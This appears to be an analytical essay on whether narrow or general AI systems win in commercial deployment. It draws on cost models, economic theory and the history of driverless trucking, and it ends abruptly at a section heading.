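# Do narrow AI systems beat general ones in commercial deployment?

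## What narrow and general mean, and how a winner would be recognised

A narrow AI system does one kind of task or works in one kind of place. A general one handles many kinds of task or place without its makers having to rebuild it for each. Mining companies use self-driving trucks that only drive around a pit, while a chatbot subscriber can get help with both a tax question and a wedding speech. A common claim is that buyers prefer narrow systems because firm limits make a system cheaper to build and easier to trust. Driverless trucking is a natural test of this claim because developers have had to choose between trucks that drive only the highway stretch of a journey and trucks that go all the way to the customer's door.

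The answer affects what sort of AI industry develops. If customers prefer narrow systems, there is room for many suppliers, each with its own data and specialty, and regulators can test much of the AI in use against a written description of its job. If customers prefer general agents, the companies that can afford to build them have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The market could also be mixed, with thousands of narrow products built on a handful of general models.

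Part of the disagreement is over what counts as narrow or general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as the model example of a specialised system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, like finding where small molecules bind.

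*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead classifies systems by whether the system or a person does the adapting when the context changes. By this test, a large language model that an engineer must re-prompt or retrain for each new use is narrow, and a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. The test is sensible for thinking about labour costs, but it would make nearly every product on the market narrow, so "narrow systems win" would be true by definition.

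*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree, on a scale from G.0, no ability at anything, to G.5, the full range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets G.1. A car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, gets G.2 because driving is a bundle of related tasks, and the 2022 version of ChatGPT gets G.3. A scale is better than a yes or no, but a single number doesn't show where the limit on a system's generality comes from, which is what matters most commercially.

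### Where a limit can sit

An AI system can be limited in what its model can do, what the product is allowed to do, or where the system operates.

A system's training limits what it can do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers build a task-specific system by collecting inputs paired with correct answers and training the system to reproduce the answers. To use it for something else, they usually have to start again. Developers first train a general-purpose model on a broader task. For a language model, they hide words in a vast body of text and train the model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which people can then use for tasks it wasn't trained to do.

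Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on data for a particular use, such as a large set of radiological images, blurs the line between narrow and general a little. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can greatly change performance on narrow tasks but usually adds little general capability. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model remains one after fine-tuning, even when the new job is a single prediction task. That seems right for commercial purposes as well, because the fine-tuned model's developer still paid for, or rented, the general model underneath.

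Limits of permission belong to the product rather than the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A company can build software that handles only customer complaints around someone else's general model and sell it as a specialised product. Article 3 of the EU AI Act calls this kind of limit the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions, in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Widening such a limit costs a provider far less than training a new model, but it isn't always free. Where the law required an assessment before sale, an unplanned change to the intended purpose counts as a "substantial modification" of the system.

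Limits of place are most familiar from driving, where engineers specify them in detail. Four examples show how the three kinds of limit combine.

| Example | What the model can do | What the product may do | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine truck | Drive a heavy vehicle | Haul material | One closed site |
| City robotaxi | Drive in mixed traffic | Carry passengers | Chosen parts of chosen cities |
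| Clinical assistant on a general-purpose model | Many unrelated tasks | Help clinicians with patient care | Any clinic that buys it |
| Personal agent | Many unrelated tasks | Browse, email and buy for its user | Any online service its user opens to it |

The mine truck is narrow by every criterion. The personal agents now sold to consumers meet almost none of the criteria, since they are limited mainly to the accounts their users connect.

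The clinical assistant is hard to classify because official definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts any system based on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, which includes the assistant. The EU AI Act also requires that the system itself can serve a variety of purposes, and an assistant that blocks everything except clinical questions might not meet that condition. A count of "narrow AI" sales could therefore include or exclude this product, and the total would depend heavily on the choice. The same model might also run the personal agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the related point that one model's profile can vary greatly with its tools and setting.

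### The operational design domain and the SAE levels

The standard vocabulary for automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering association. It defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions in which the system is specifically designed to work, including geography, weather, time of day and type of road. One of its examples is a truck that collects parts inside a sea port and takes them along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight only. Driving the same route at night would be outside that domain.

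SAE also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which the top two matter here. A Level 4 system does all of the driving and, if something fails, brings the vehicle to a safe state without help from anyone on board, but only within its operational design domain. A Level 5 system does the same with no designed-in restrictions, anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. Conditions that would stop that person, such as a flooded road, may also stop a Level 5 car. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 therefore removes limits of place, but a Level 5 car would still be narrow in task, since all it does is drive.

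SAE says explicitly that its numbered levels do not rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. Manufacturers assign the levels as a statement of design intent, because no practical set of tests could verify them. Level 4 includes airport people movers, which have run on enclosed tracks for decades, and would also include a truck able to cross a continent. Hearing that a company "has reached Level 4" is therefore nearly useless for judging how limited its product is, unless one also knows the domain the product is designed for. The mine truck has no level, because the taxonomy covers publicly accessible roads and not closed mines, and the idea of a design domain applies to it only by analogy.

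According to a footnote in the SAE document, a manufacturer may restrict the domain for business reasons unrelated to technology, such as revenue potential or risk management. A truck may stay on the highway because its software cannot cope with city streets, because a regulator has not approved it for them, or because its owner does not expect to make money there. An observer cannot tell which reason applies by watching the truck. Only the last reason supports the claim that markets favour limited systems, and it does so only partly.

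### What would count as winning

People who say one kind of AI is winning rarely say by what measure. The most concrete measure is the number of vehicles or licences in service that customers pay for, excluding pilots and demonstrations. Revenue also reflects how much customers pay. Profit is a stricter test, because investors can keep a money-losing service running for years. Market share compares a system with its rivals, or with people doing the same work. Survival, meaning whether the product is still on sale, is the crudest measure and takes the longest to assess.

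These measures can easily pick different winners, even for the same technology. McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* forecasts the use of driverless heavy trucks in 2035. Its projections may turn out badly wrong, but they put a different region first on each of three measures. The United States leads on adoption, with driverless trucks making up 13 percent of heavy trucks on the road, against 11 percent in China and 4 percent in Europe. China has the largest market, at about $327 billion, compared with $178 billion in the United States. Europe has the largest potential savings in the cost of running a truck, but the slowest adoption.

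Share is also a problem as a measure because it depends on the denominator. For example, a system can do all the haulage at one mine but only a tiny fraction of the world's freight.

Revenue is also an ambiguous measure when one product is built on another. If a hospital pays for a clinical assistant, and the assistant's maker passes part of the money to the company whose model it runs on, then the narrow product and the general model have both won, at different levels. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) found the same confusion in older research on how one design comes to dominate a product class. Some studies looked at whole products and others at components. They measured dominance by sales revenue, the value of shipments, the percentage of models that shared certain features, or the number of firms that adopted a standard. The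 timing of the measurement also matters, because dominance can be temporary. In one study the paper reviewed, aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and variety then grew as aircraft came to provide a wider range of services.

A general model could beat a specialised one on every test while the specialised model's maker keeps all its customers, so better performance alone does not show which has won commercially. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2011), a study of 36 technologies in seven markets, distinguishes three kinds of disruption, according to a summary by Foresight for Development. A technology is disrupted when a new one passes it on the main dimension of performance. A firm is disrupted when a rival using the new technology passes it in market share. The third kind is disruption of demand, and any of the three can happen without the others.

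Profit sustained over several years is the closest measure of what "the market prefers" should mean. For young companies it is often the hardest figure to get, so paid units, tracked over time, will often have to be used instead.

### Three hypotheses

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that narrow systems have a lasting advantage. Computing power and training effort are finite, so whatever goes to unrelated tasks is unavailable for the one a customer cares about. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at each, when the tasks conflict. Customers then pass over systems that are too expensive or too inaccurate for the job. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise, but they deny that it affects their argument. Engineers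 will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, they say, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

That reply is fair but incomplete. They also allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by routing each request to a dedicated part of the model. A buyer would still see one general product. The argument is about how capable systems work inside, so it doesn't settle what companies will sell.

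If narrowness is a lasting advantage, we would expect narrow systems to keep their customers and margins even after general ones become good at the same work. We would also expect most companies that could broaden their systems cheaply to choose not to, and any that tried broadening to perform worse than those that stayed narrow.

The second hypothesis is that limits are a first step. McKinsey expects driverless trucks to begin by running between transfer hubs, then shift gradually to running between distribution centres from 2027 to 2040. Every hub-to-hub trip requires a detour to the hub, a trailer swap, a pre-departure check and a manual drive at each end. These steps cost the same however short the highway stretch is, and McKinsey thinks they are likely to wipe out the profit on routes under 100 miles. This gives companies a continuing reason to expand their limits. McKinsey calls the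 later stage "full autonomy", though it is still Level 4.

The idea has roots in the older theory of disruptive technologies, in which a product starts in a niche, improves, and then takes the mass market. That theory offers only weak support. Sood and Tellis criticised its definitions as circular, and their data contradicted its account of how such technologies behave. Still, the hypothesis clearly predicts that a dated record of each AI company should show its domain growing to include more roads, more weather conditions and more kinds of customer, with people paying for the service in the added territory. Announcements alone would not count as evidence of growth, and retreats would count against the hypothesis.

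The remaining view is that general systems win outright. If this is right, they should take work from narrow products in those products' own fields, without starting out as narrow products themselves. Makers of specialised models should lose customers, leave the business, or rebuild their products on someone else's general model.

Two simulated markets gave opposite results. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) simulates a market in which a routing rule divides requests among competing AI agents. Researchers replaced one generalist agent with a specialist and measured how much of the original traffic it kept. A web-search specialist kept up to 94 percent under a rule based on relative scores and 63 percent under a router that had learned from experience. A mathematics specialist kept 21 and 13 percent, respectively. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid in auctions to work on financial research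 questions. The researchers added an agent with access to all four available tools, but it did not take over. Specialised agents still won auctions frequently, apparently because the generalist's instructions had to cover so much that they became broad and cautious.

The mix of work is one likely reason for the difference. A mathematics agent is no use for most requests when the work is varied, but every job in the second market was in finance, and each specialist could take the part that suited it. Neither market had paying customers, so neither result should count for much against commercial records.

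Telling the hypotheses apart requires evidence over time. On any single date, a market full of narrow systems could equally mean that their limits are lasting or that they are first steps toward broader systems, so a count of limited products in service proves little. Each kind of limit also needs to be judged separately. If a truck developer such as Aurora extends its routes from highway depots to customers' loading docks, it has dropped a limit of place, but its software still only drives.

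## Economic theory: when a specialised system is worth building

A company deciding between a narrow system and a general one can start by comparing what each would cost per finished task. Building or adapting a narrow system for the job costs a fixed sum, F_n, which the company spreads over the number of tasks the system will do, Q. Each task has a running cost, c_n, for things like computing power or fuel. Some tasks go wrong, and if the chance of failure is p_n and the average loss from a failure is L, failures add p_n·L to the cost of an average task. People also have to do whatever falls outside the system's limits, and the average cost of that work per task is the handover cost, H. The comparison is then:

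- Narrow: F_n/Q + c_n + p_n·L + H
- General: F_g/Q + c_g + p_g·L

F_g covers only the cost of getting the general system ready for this use. A company that rents someone else's model pays for its development through the price, c_g. The general system has no handover cost because the formula assumes it can do everything. Real general systems also pass some work to people, so H is better understood as the extra handover caused by the narrow system's limits.

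People usually argue for narrow systems because limiting their scope lowers the other costs, especially the chance of failure, and against them because of H.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a retailer expects a million support emails. It could spend $500,000 on a small system that answers questions about refunds and deliveries for a tenth of a cent each. One email in ten is about something else and goes to a person, who answers it for $4, so H is 40 cents per email. Or the retailer could spend $20,000 setting up a rented general-purpose model that answers everything for 2 cents an email. With either system, one reply in a thousand causes a $10 loss.

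Now suppose, using invented figures, that a freight company expects to make a million truck trips. A highway-only system costs $200 million to develop and $400 a trip to run. Local drivers cover both ends of each trip for a total of $300. The system has one serious crash per million trips, at a loss of $10 million. A door-to-door system costs $300 million to develop and the same $400 a trip to run, and it needs no local drivers. But city streets are harder to drive, and it has a serious crash once every 10,000 trips.

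| Cost per task | Emails, narrow | Emails, general | Trucks, narrow | Trucks, general | Trucks, general, a tenth of the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, F/Q | $0.50 | $0.02 | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| Running, c | $0.001 | $0.02 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Failures, p·L | $0.01 | $0.01 | $10 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Handover, H | $0.40 | none | $300 | none | none |
| Total | $0.911 | $0.05 | $910 | $1,700 | $800 |

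The general model is much cheaper for emails, and more volume would not change that. As volume grows, the narrow system's building cost per email approaches zero, but each email would still cost 41 cents, nearly all of it for handovers. With no handovers, the narrow system would become cheaper at about 25 million emails, when its lower running cost would have recovered the extra $480,000 spent on building it. Even at very large volumes, it is cheaper only if H stays below 1.9 cents, which means that people answer fewer than about one email in 200.

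In the truck example, the result depends almost entirely on crashes. The general truck costs $700 a trip before any failures and the narrow one costs $910 in total, so the two break even when the general truck's failures cost $210 a trip, or about one crash in 48,000 trips. Reaching that rate takes slightly less than a fivefold improvement. After a tenfold improvement, the general truck is $110 cheaper per trip, though it still crashes ten times as often as the narrow one. The company accepts the extra crashes because they cost it less than the local drivers did.

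The result therefore depends heavily on L. If a serious crash also led a regulator to suspend the whole fleet, bringing the true loss to $50 million, the narrow truck would cost $950 a trip and the improved general truck $1,200. If the company paid for only part of the damage it caused, it would switch earlier than the public might like.

In the example, the local drivers cost $300 million over a million trips. Removing the limit could therefore save the company at most $300 million, before it pays for the extra development and the extra crashes. Where H is tiny, the developer has little to gain from broadening the system.

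### Market size

The model in Bresnahan and Gambardella's *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* (1998) centres on the difference between two kinds of market growth, which a single figure for volume does not separate. When one use gets bigger, a dedicated technology becomes more attractive, because that use alone can cover the fixed cost. When the number of different uses increases, the advantage moves to an independent supplier of a general technology, which each user then adapts.

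In the email example, leaving out handovers, the cheaper system depends on how the emails are divided among companies. One company with 50 million emails would pay about $1.05 million for the narrow system and $1.52 million for the general one. If the same 50 million emails were split evenly among fifty companies with slightly different products and policies, fifty narrow systems would cost about $25.6 million in total, while fifty adaptations of the general model would cost about $2.5 million.

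By this reasoning, long-haul freight is one of the more promising markets for narrow systems, because it is a single huge and fairly uniform use. Office work is less promising because it is closer to thousands of small uses. But the general technology in the model is an input, so even where it is widely adopted, there is plenty of room for specialised products built on it. The two kinds of supplier then bargain over how to split the revenue.

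Developers can also change how general their technology is. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (Gross, 2018) finds that farmers first adopted tractors quickly for a limited set of jobs, and that tractors spread to other work only after the technology became more general. Gross finds this order consistent with a model in which research can go into either specific-purpose or general-purpose features. It also fits the hypothesis that limited scope is a first step, although tractors are only one case.

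### A rival that keeps improving

The cost comparison covers a single point in time, but a buyer who invests in a specialised system is committed to it for years while general systems improve. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) modelled this problem for computer chips in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. A universal chip can run any program, while a specialised chip does fewer kinds of calculation but does them faster. The specialised chip usually costs more because its maker has to recover the design cost from fewer sales.

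For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could instead get a series of universal chips over T years, each better than the last. The specialised chip is worth buying if its steady performance adds up to more over those years than the rising performance of the universal chips. The two are equal when:

P_s/P_u = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T · ln(1 + λ))

On the left is the specialised chip's speed advantage at the start. λ is the yearly improvement in universal chips, and the right-hand side is their average performance over the period, as a multiple of where they began. T depends on how many specialised chips the maker produces:

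T = (m/2) · (1 + D/(κN))

m is how long buyers keep a universal chip, about four years. D is the fixed cost of the specialised chip, about $30 million. κ is the variable cost of each chip of either kind, about $50, and N is the number produced. The 2 reflects that each universal chip's share of fixed costs roughly equals its variable cost, so it costs about $100 in total.

In a production run of 167,000 specialised chips, the fixed cost adds about $180 to each chip, bringing its total cost to $230. That is the price of 2.3 universal chips, or enough to pay for a little over nine years of upgrades. From 2000 to 2004, universal chips improved by about 48 percent a year. At that rate they would be about 37 times as fast after nine years, and about ten times as fast on average over the period. A specialised chip would therefore have to start out about ten times as fast as a universal one to break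 even. At the 8 percent rate of 2008 to 2013, it would have to start out only about one and a half times as fast.

Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a maker would need to produce for specialisation to pay:

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
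| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

A modest advantage was nearly worthless against a fast-improving rival but became valuable once the rival slowed down. For AI, this means that a specialised model's lead over today's general models is weak evidence that it was a good investment. How fast general models are catching up matters at least as much, and while they are catching up quickly, the case for building a specialised model from scratch is weak.

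The chip model doesn't apply perfectly to AI. A chip's design is fixed when someone buys it, but the maker of a specialised AI product can often switch the product to a newer general AI model and pay only part of F_n again. In the chip model, doubling the speed also doubles the value, whereas a retailer whose emails already get correct answers gains little from a better AI model. The chip model also has no term for failures, which decided the truck example.

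Two other effects in the paper could matter for AI. The first is the cost of rewriting software for a specialised chip, assumed to be $11 a line, or about $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. That cost discourages buyers from specialising, but it also discourages those who have specialised from going back. The second is a feedback loop. Sales of universal chips fund their improvement, so when some buyers leave, progress slows and specialised chips become attractive to more of the remaining buyers. The loop can also run the other way, with a growing general market funding faster progress, so a specialised system that is viable today could lose its advantage.

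### Many services or one agent

Those models largely take the available technologies as given, but writers on AI have argued about which kinds of system developers will have reason to build. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the fullest case for bounded systems.

Drexler observes that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability. Customers will keep wanting new services, and AI can help provide them by automating more and more of AI development. General capability could then come from a growing collection of services, including one that builds new services. Drexler concludes that a single self-improving agent would offer customers no compelling extra value.

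In the cost comparison, this is mainly a prediction that F_n and H will both fall. If AI systems do most of the development, a new narrow system might cost very little to build. If another AI service takes the work outside one service's limits, nobody has to pay a person to do it. In the email example, a narrow system that cost $20,000 to build and needed no handovers would cost 3.1 cents an email, compared with 5 cents for the general model.

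Drexler also argues that specialisation is a better way to learn and work. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so people learn them separately and in parallel. He expects the same to hold for machines. His example is a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks and a managing component that sent each sentence fragment to a few of them. The experts all began with the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

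This part of Drexler's argument has held up poorly. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system across the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that could mean. A single language model now answers questions about organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations. Users of the translation system would also have seen a single product.

The rest of Drexler's argument has held up better, because he never required a bounded service to have narrow knowledge. A translation system does one bounded job, but does it better with some knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. By this standard, a clinical assistant built on a general-purpose model is a bounded service, and so are many AI products now on sale.

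But the theory then rules out very little. Drexler's collection of services includes one that coordinates the rest behind a seamless interface, and he treats "comprehensive" as effectively equivalent to "general". A customer using that interface could not easily tell the collection from a single general agent. His case is stronger as an argument that society could get the benefits of general AI without building risky self-modifying agents than as a forecast of what people will buy. He accepts that general agents will probably arrive unless someone prevents it, because so many people want to build them.

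*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the opposing case. A tool AI, such as a route planner, only provides information, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent AI takes the action itself. Gwern argues that customers want results rather than advice. In the essay's example, someone using a route planner wants to be at the destination without having to drive there.

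People in the middle of an automated process also slow it down. The essay uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that aren't sped up limit the gains from speeding up the others. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can't make those decisions more than twice as fast. A company therefore gains more from removing the supervisor as the software improves.

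The same thing happens to handover costs. In the truck example, local drivers account for about a third of the narrow system's cost of $910 a trip. If every other cost halved for both kinds of truck, the drivers would account for half of the narrow system's cost, and the improved general truck's lead would grow from $110 a trip to about $205. Cheaper AI therefore increases the disadvantage of systems that leave work for people, unless the cost of the people falls too.

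Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better. An AI system that can choose its own training examples, or decide how long to work on a problem, gets more out of the same resources. A set of random robot-arm movements might not include any successful grips, but an agent can try its best idea, see what happens and try again. The essay adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool.

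The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the cost of reaching that point. Being able to hold back safely doesn't make an agent useful to a buyer if it still sometimes acts when it shouldn't, which is why p_g·L was so large for the door-to-door truck. Gwern accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train, and that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. He thinks the economic pressure will remain regardless, which seems right, but a company can't tell from that pressure alone whether to switch this year or in twenty years.

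A more serious problem is that the distinction between tools and agents is different from the one between narrow and general systems. A mine truck is an agent with one job, and a chatbot that can only answer questions is a general tool. One of the essay's own examples, AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself after first learning from human games. That is good evidence for training systems through action, but AlphaGo plays only Go. Gwern's argument is strong against any limit that puts a person between the system and the result, but much weaker against a narrow system that finishes its job alone. It applies partly to hub-to-hub trucking, because the truck drives the highway by itself but needs people at both ends.

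Drexler partly answers the point about speed. He agrees that the need for speed often favours handing quick, tactical decisions to AI, but says that quality matters more in strategic planning, and that senior people will probably choose to keep their authority over it. A few human decisions a year would add almost nothing to the average cost of a task. The two writers therefore disagree mainly about how much commercial work is like trading rather than strategy, and neither gives figures.

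### The bitter lesson and the case for specialists

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is about how to build AI, though people often cite it as a reason to expect general systems to win. Sutton argues that programs containing researchers' own understanding of a subject do well at first and then level off, and that methods based on search or learning overtake them because computation keeps getting cheaper.

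Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In all of them the method was general, but the product could still be narrow. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won through massive search on special hardware and software. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and the resulting systems still only recognised speech. So the lesson counts against systems whose advantage comes from hand-written expert rules. A company that trains a large model only on driving, using all the data and computing power it can get, is following Sutton's advice.

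The lesson also depends on the time horizon. Sutton says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, and that the extra computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A product that recovers its costs in two years could profit from expert rules even if a general method makes them obsolete in five. The cost comparison should therefore spread F_n over no more years than the rules will stay useful.

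Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, made the most direct recent case for specialisation in February 2026. Besides arguing from limited resources and conflicting tasks, they rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarise as showing that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They infer that a system focused on fewer tasks will usually do better at them, because an algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it faces.

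The theorem is a weak basis for predictions about markets because it covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern anyone would care about. Customers want help with a small set of closely related problems. Writing a contract and summarising a medical record both require an understanding of language, so effort spent on one can help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a model can perform better when it learns tasks with shared structure together. Researchers have to measure how often commercial tasks help each other and how often they interfere.

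Their argument about planning is more useful. Choosing a good sequence of actions can become intractable when a system must be ready for any environment and any goal. A system that faces fewer situations can exploit their regularities and avoid the worst cases. This could plausibly give a highway truck a lower p_n, and perhaps a lower c_n, than a truck that must also handle alleys, school crossings and loading docks. The size of the saving depends on how much harder those places are.

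The paper is also awkward to use as a prediction that narrow products will win. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They object to calling this general, but a supplier whose technology could take on any new job quickly and cheaply would have a very low F in every market, which is the commercial advantage that people usually attribute to general systems. The paper gives theory and examples, but no figures on what specialists or generalists cost to build, run or correct.

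### What only data can settle

The formula makes it fairly clear which figures a company needs, but two of them are hard to estimate. Handover costs depend on local wages and on how often work falls outside the system's limits, and a company may not know either until it has customers. Building costs are hard to assign when the software for a highway truck also makes up most of the software for a door-to-door truck. In that case F_n is partly an early payment towards F_g, and choosing between narrow and general means choosing which to build first.

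Failures are harder still to account for. Multiplying p by L works well when failures are independent and the company can absorb each one. But a faulty update can affect every truck in a fleet on the same night, and a company that this would bankrupt should consider more than its average cost per trip.

Rare failures also take a long time to measure. If a fleet completes n trips without a serious crash, the upper limit on its crash rate, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n by a standard rule of thumb. Showing that the general truck has reached the break-even rate of one crash in 48,000 trips would take roughly 143,000 trips without a crash. Showing that the narrow truck crashes only once in a million trips would take three million crash-free trips, three times as many as the company in the example expected to run.

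## Case history: driverless trucks on public highways

Long-distance trucking looked like an ideal first job for self-driving vehicles because freight moves along the same interstates every day, drivers' pay is a large part of the cost, and trucks that stay on the highway don't have to handle school crossings. For most of the past decade, developers planned to run their trucks hub-to-hub, with people driving the stretches at either end. According to *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, an early 2026 survey by the trade newspaper Transport Topics, the leading developers have mostly moved on from that plan. They now want their trucks to carry freight direct-to-customer, driving from one customer's site to another, including on local streets. So far, their trucks do much less of this than the companies plan.

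### The first wave

In October 2016 Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, sent a truckload of Budweiser about 120 miles through Colorado. The truck drove itself on the highway while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment, and the driver took the wheel at either end. Uber closed its truck programme less than two years later.

In 2019, Starsky Robotics ran a truck with no one in the cab for about nine miles on Florida's Turnpike. It planned to have remote drivers handle the start and end of each trip over a video link. The company closed in early 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that progress had slowed as the remaining problems became rarer and harder, and that investors had shown little interest in safety engineering.

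Locomation tried an even more limited design, in which a person drove the lead truck and a second truck followed it automatically while its own driver rested. The company closed in 2023. Embark planned a network of transfer yards beside highways. Investors valued the company at about $5 billion in late 2021, and it sold for $71 million a year and a half later.

TuSimple came closest to a working service. In December 2021 it sent a truck with nobody aboard 80 miles from a rail yard in Tucson to a distribution centre in Phoenix, on a route that included surface streets. Four months later another of its trucks, with a safety driver aboard, swerved across an Arizona interstate into a concrete barrier after acting on a steering command that was minutes out of date. TuSimple wound down its American business at the end of 2023 and later moved into animation and video games. Waymo shelved its truck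 programme in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the sector in the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects. Most of these companies meant to stay on the highway, and Locomation's convoys were the most restricted of all, but their failures are weak evidence against narrow systems. The companies had very few customers and did not lose them to rivals with broader systems. Most ran short of money before they had a product. TuSimple's crash came from a software fault that could have happened on any kind of road.

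Waymo's retreat from trucking is more informative because the company could fund either highway freight or city taxis, and it chose taxis, which involve more varied driving. That counts a little against the idea that the simplest-looking domain is the best business, though it is one company's decision and its taxis were already much closer to earning money.

### Why highways were harder than they looked

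The argument for starting on highways was that less happens there. Traffic moves in one direction, there are no traffic lights, and pedestrians are not supposed to be on the road. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, disputed this at an industry panel in January 2026, saying that highway driving had turned out to be "just differently hard", Transport Topics reported. He said that all the strange things that happen in a city also happen on the freeway, less often but with much more energy involved. Aurora's trucks occasionally encounter people running across several lanes of 60 mph traffic.

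Much of the difference comes from stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes start to work, and a is the rate at which they slow the truck. Suppose the delay is half a second and the brakes slow a loaded truck by 4 metres per second every second, which is plausible on a dry road. From 30 mph the truck stops in about 29 metres. From 65 mph it needs about 120 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a wet road halves the rate of slowing, the truck needs about 226 metres from 65 mph.

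The truck therefore has to recognise a hazard from much further away than a city car does. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses sent out at fixed angles, so the pulses spread apart as they travel. With pulses a tenth of a degree apart, each sweep hits a person half a metre wide about six times at 50 metres, but only once or twice at 200 metres. The software has to use those few points, along with camera and radar data, to tell a person from a strip of tyre or a plastic bag. It can't brake for everything, because an emergency stop on a highway is itself dangerous.

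Rare events are also harder to study. If trucks meet some hazard once in a million highway miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to see it 30 times. Developers now rely on simulation to make up for the shortage of real examples. Felix Heide, the head of AI at Torc Robotics, told Transport Topics that Torc's system can go through a human driver's lifetime of scenarios in about an hour. Lior Ron, a co-founder of Otto who is now chief operating officer of the truck developer Waabi, said that AI lets Waabi's system generalise from highways to surface streets without billions of miles of road tests. If that is right, streets add much less to the cost of development than people assumed in 2016. But simulated hazards are useful only if they resemble real ones, and developers have the least real data for checking simulations of the rarest hazards.

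Waymo's taxi service offers some support for Urmson's view. Its taxis carried paying passengers through city streets with nobody at the wheel for about five years before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public.

Drivers also have jobs to do when the truck isn't moving. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put reflective triangles or flares on the road within ten minutes. A truck with nobody aboard can't do this. Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, and the federal regulator refused in December 2024. Aurora sued, and the regulator granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. The obstacle was unrelated to how well the software drove, and keeping the truck off city streets didn't remove it.

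All of this weakens the case for a highway-only system, which in the earlier cost comparison depended mainly on a much lower chance of a serious crash. If highways are nearly as hard as streets, staying on them adds less safety than developers expected, though it still adds some. A truck that delivers directly to customers has to handle both highways and streets, so it can't be easier to prove safe than a highway-only truck. Urmson also has a commercial reason to play down the difference between highways and streets, since Aurora is selling customers the idea of delivery to their doors.

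### A trip between two hubs

A hub-to-hub delivery replaces one journey with three:

1. A local driver couples a tractor to the loaded trailer at the customer's site and takes it to a hub near the highway.
2. Hub staff uncouple the trailer and attach it to a driverless tractor, connecting the air and electrical lines.
3. They inspect the truck, fuel it and release it for the trip.
4. The truck drives itself to the highway, along it, and off again to a second hub, while people at a control centre follow its progress.
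5. Staff at the second hub move the trailer to another local tractor.
6. A second local driver takes it to its destination.

Someone couples and uncouples the trailer three times, compared with once on an ordinary trip. Urmson objects to the model on the grounds that freight companies want to touch the truck as few times as possible. Each swap can also cause a wait, because the local driver, the trailer and the driverless tractor have to be in the same yard at about the same time.

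The hubs do have advantages. Their staff can check tyres, clean sensors and deal with paperwork, which someone has to do when there is no driver. Hubs also keep the expensive tractor working. A driverless truck that waits three hours at a warehouse to be unloaded earns nothing during that time, while one that drops its trailer at a hub can leave with another. Large customers can get the same benefit by keeping spare trailers in their own yards, but small ones often can't.

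### The break-even distance

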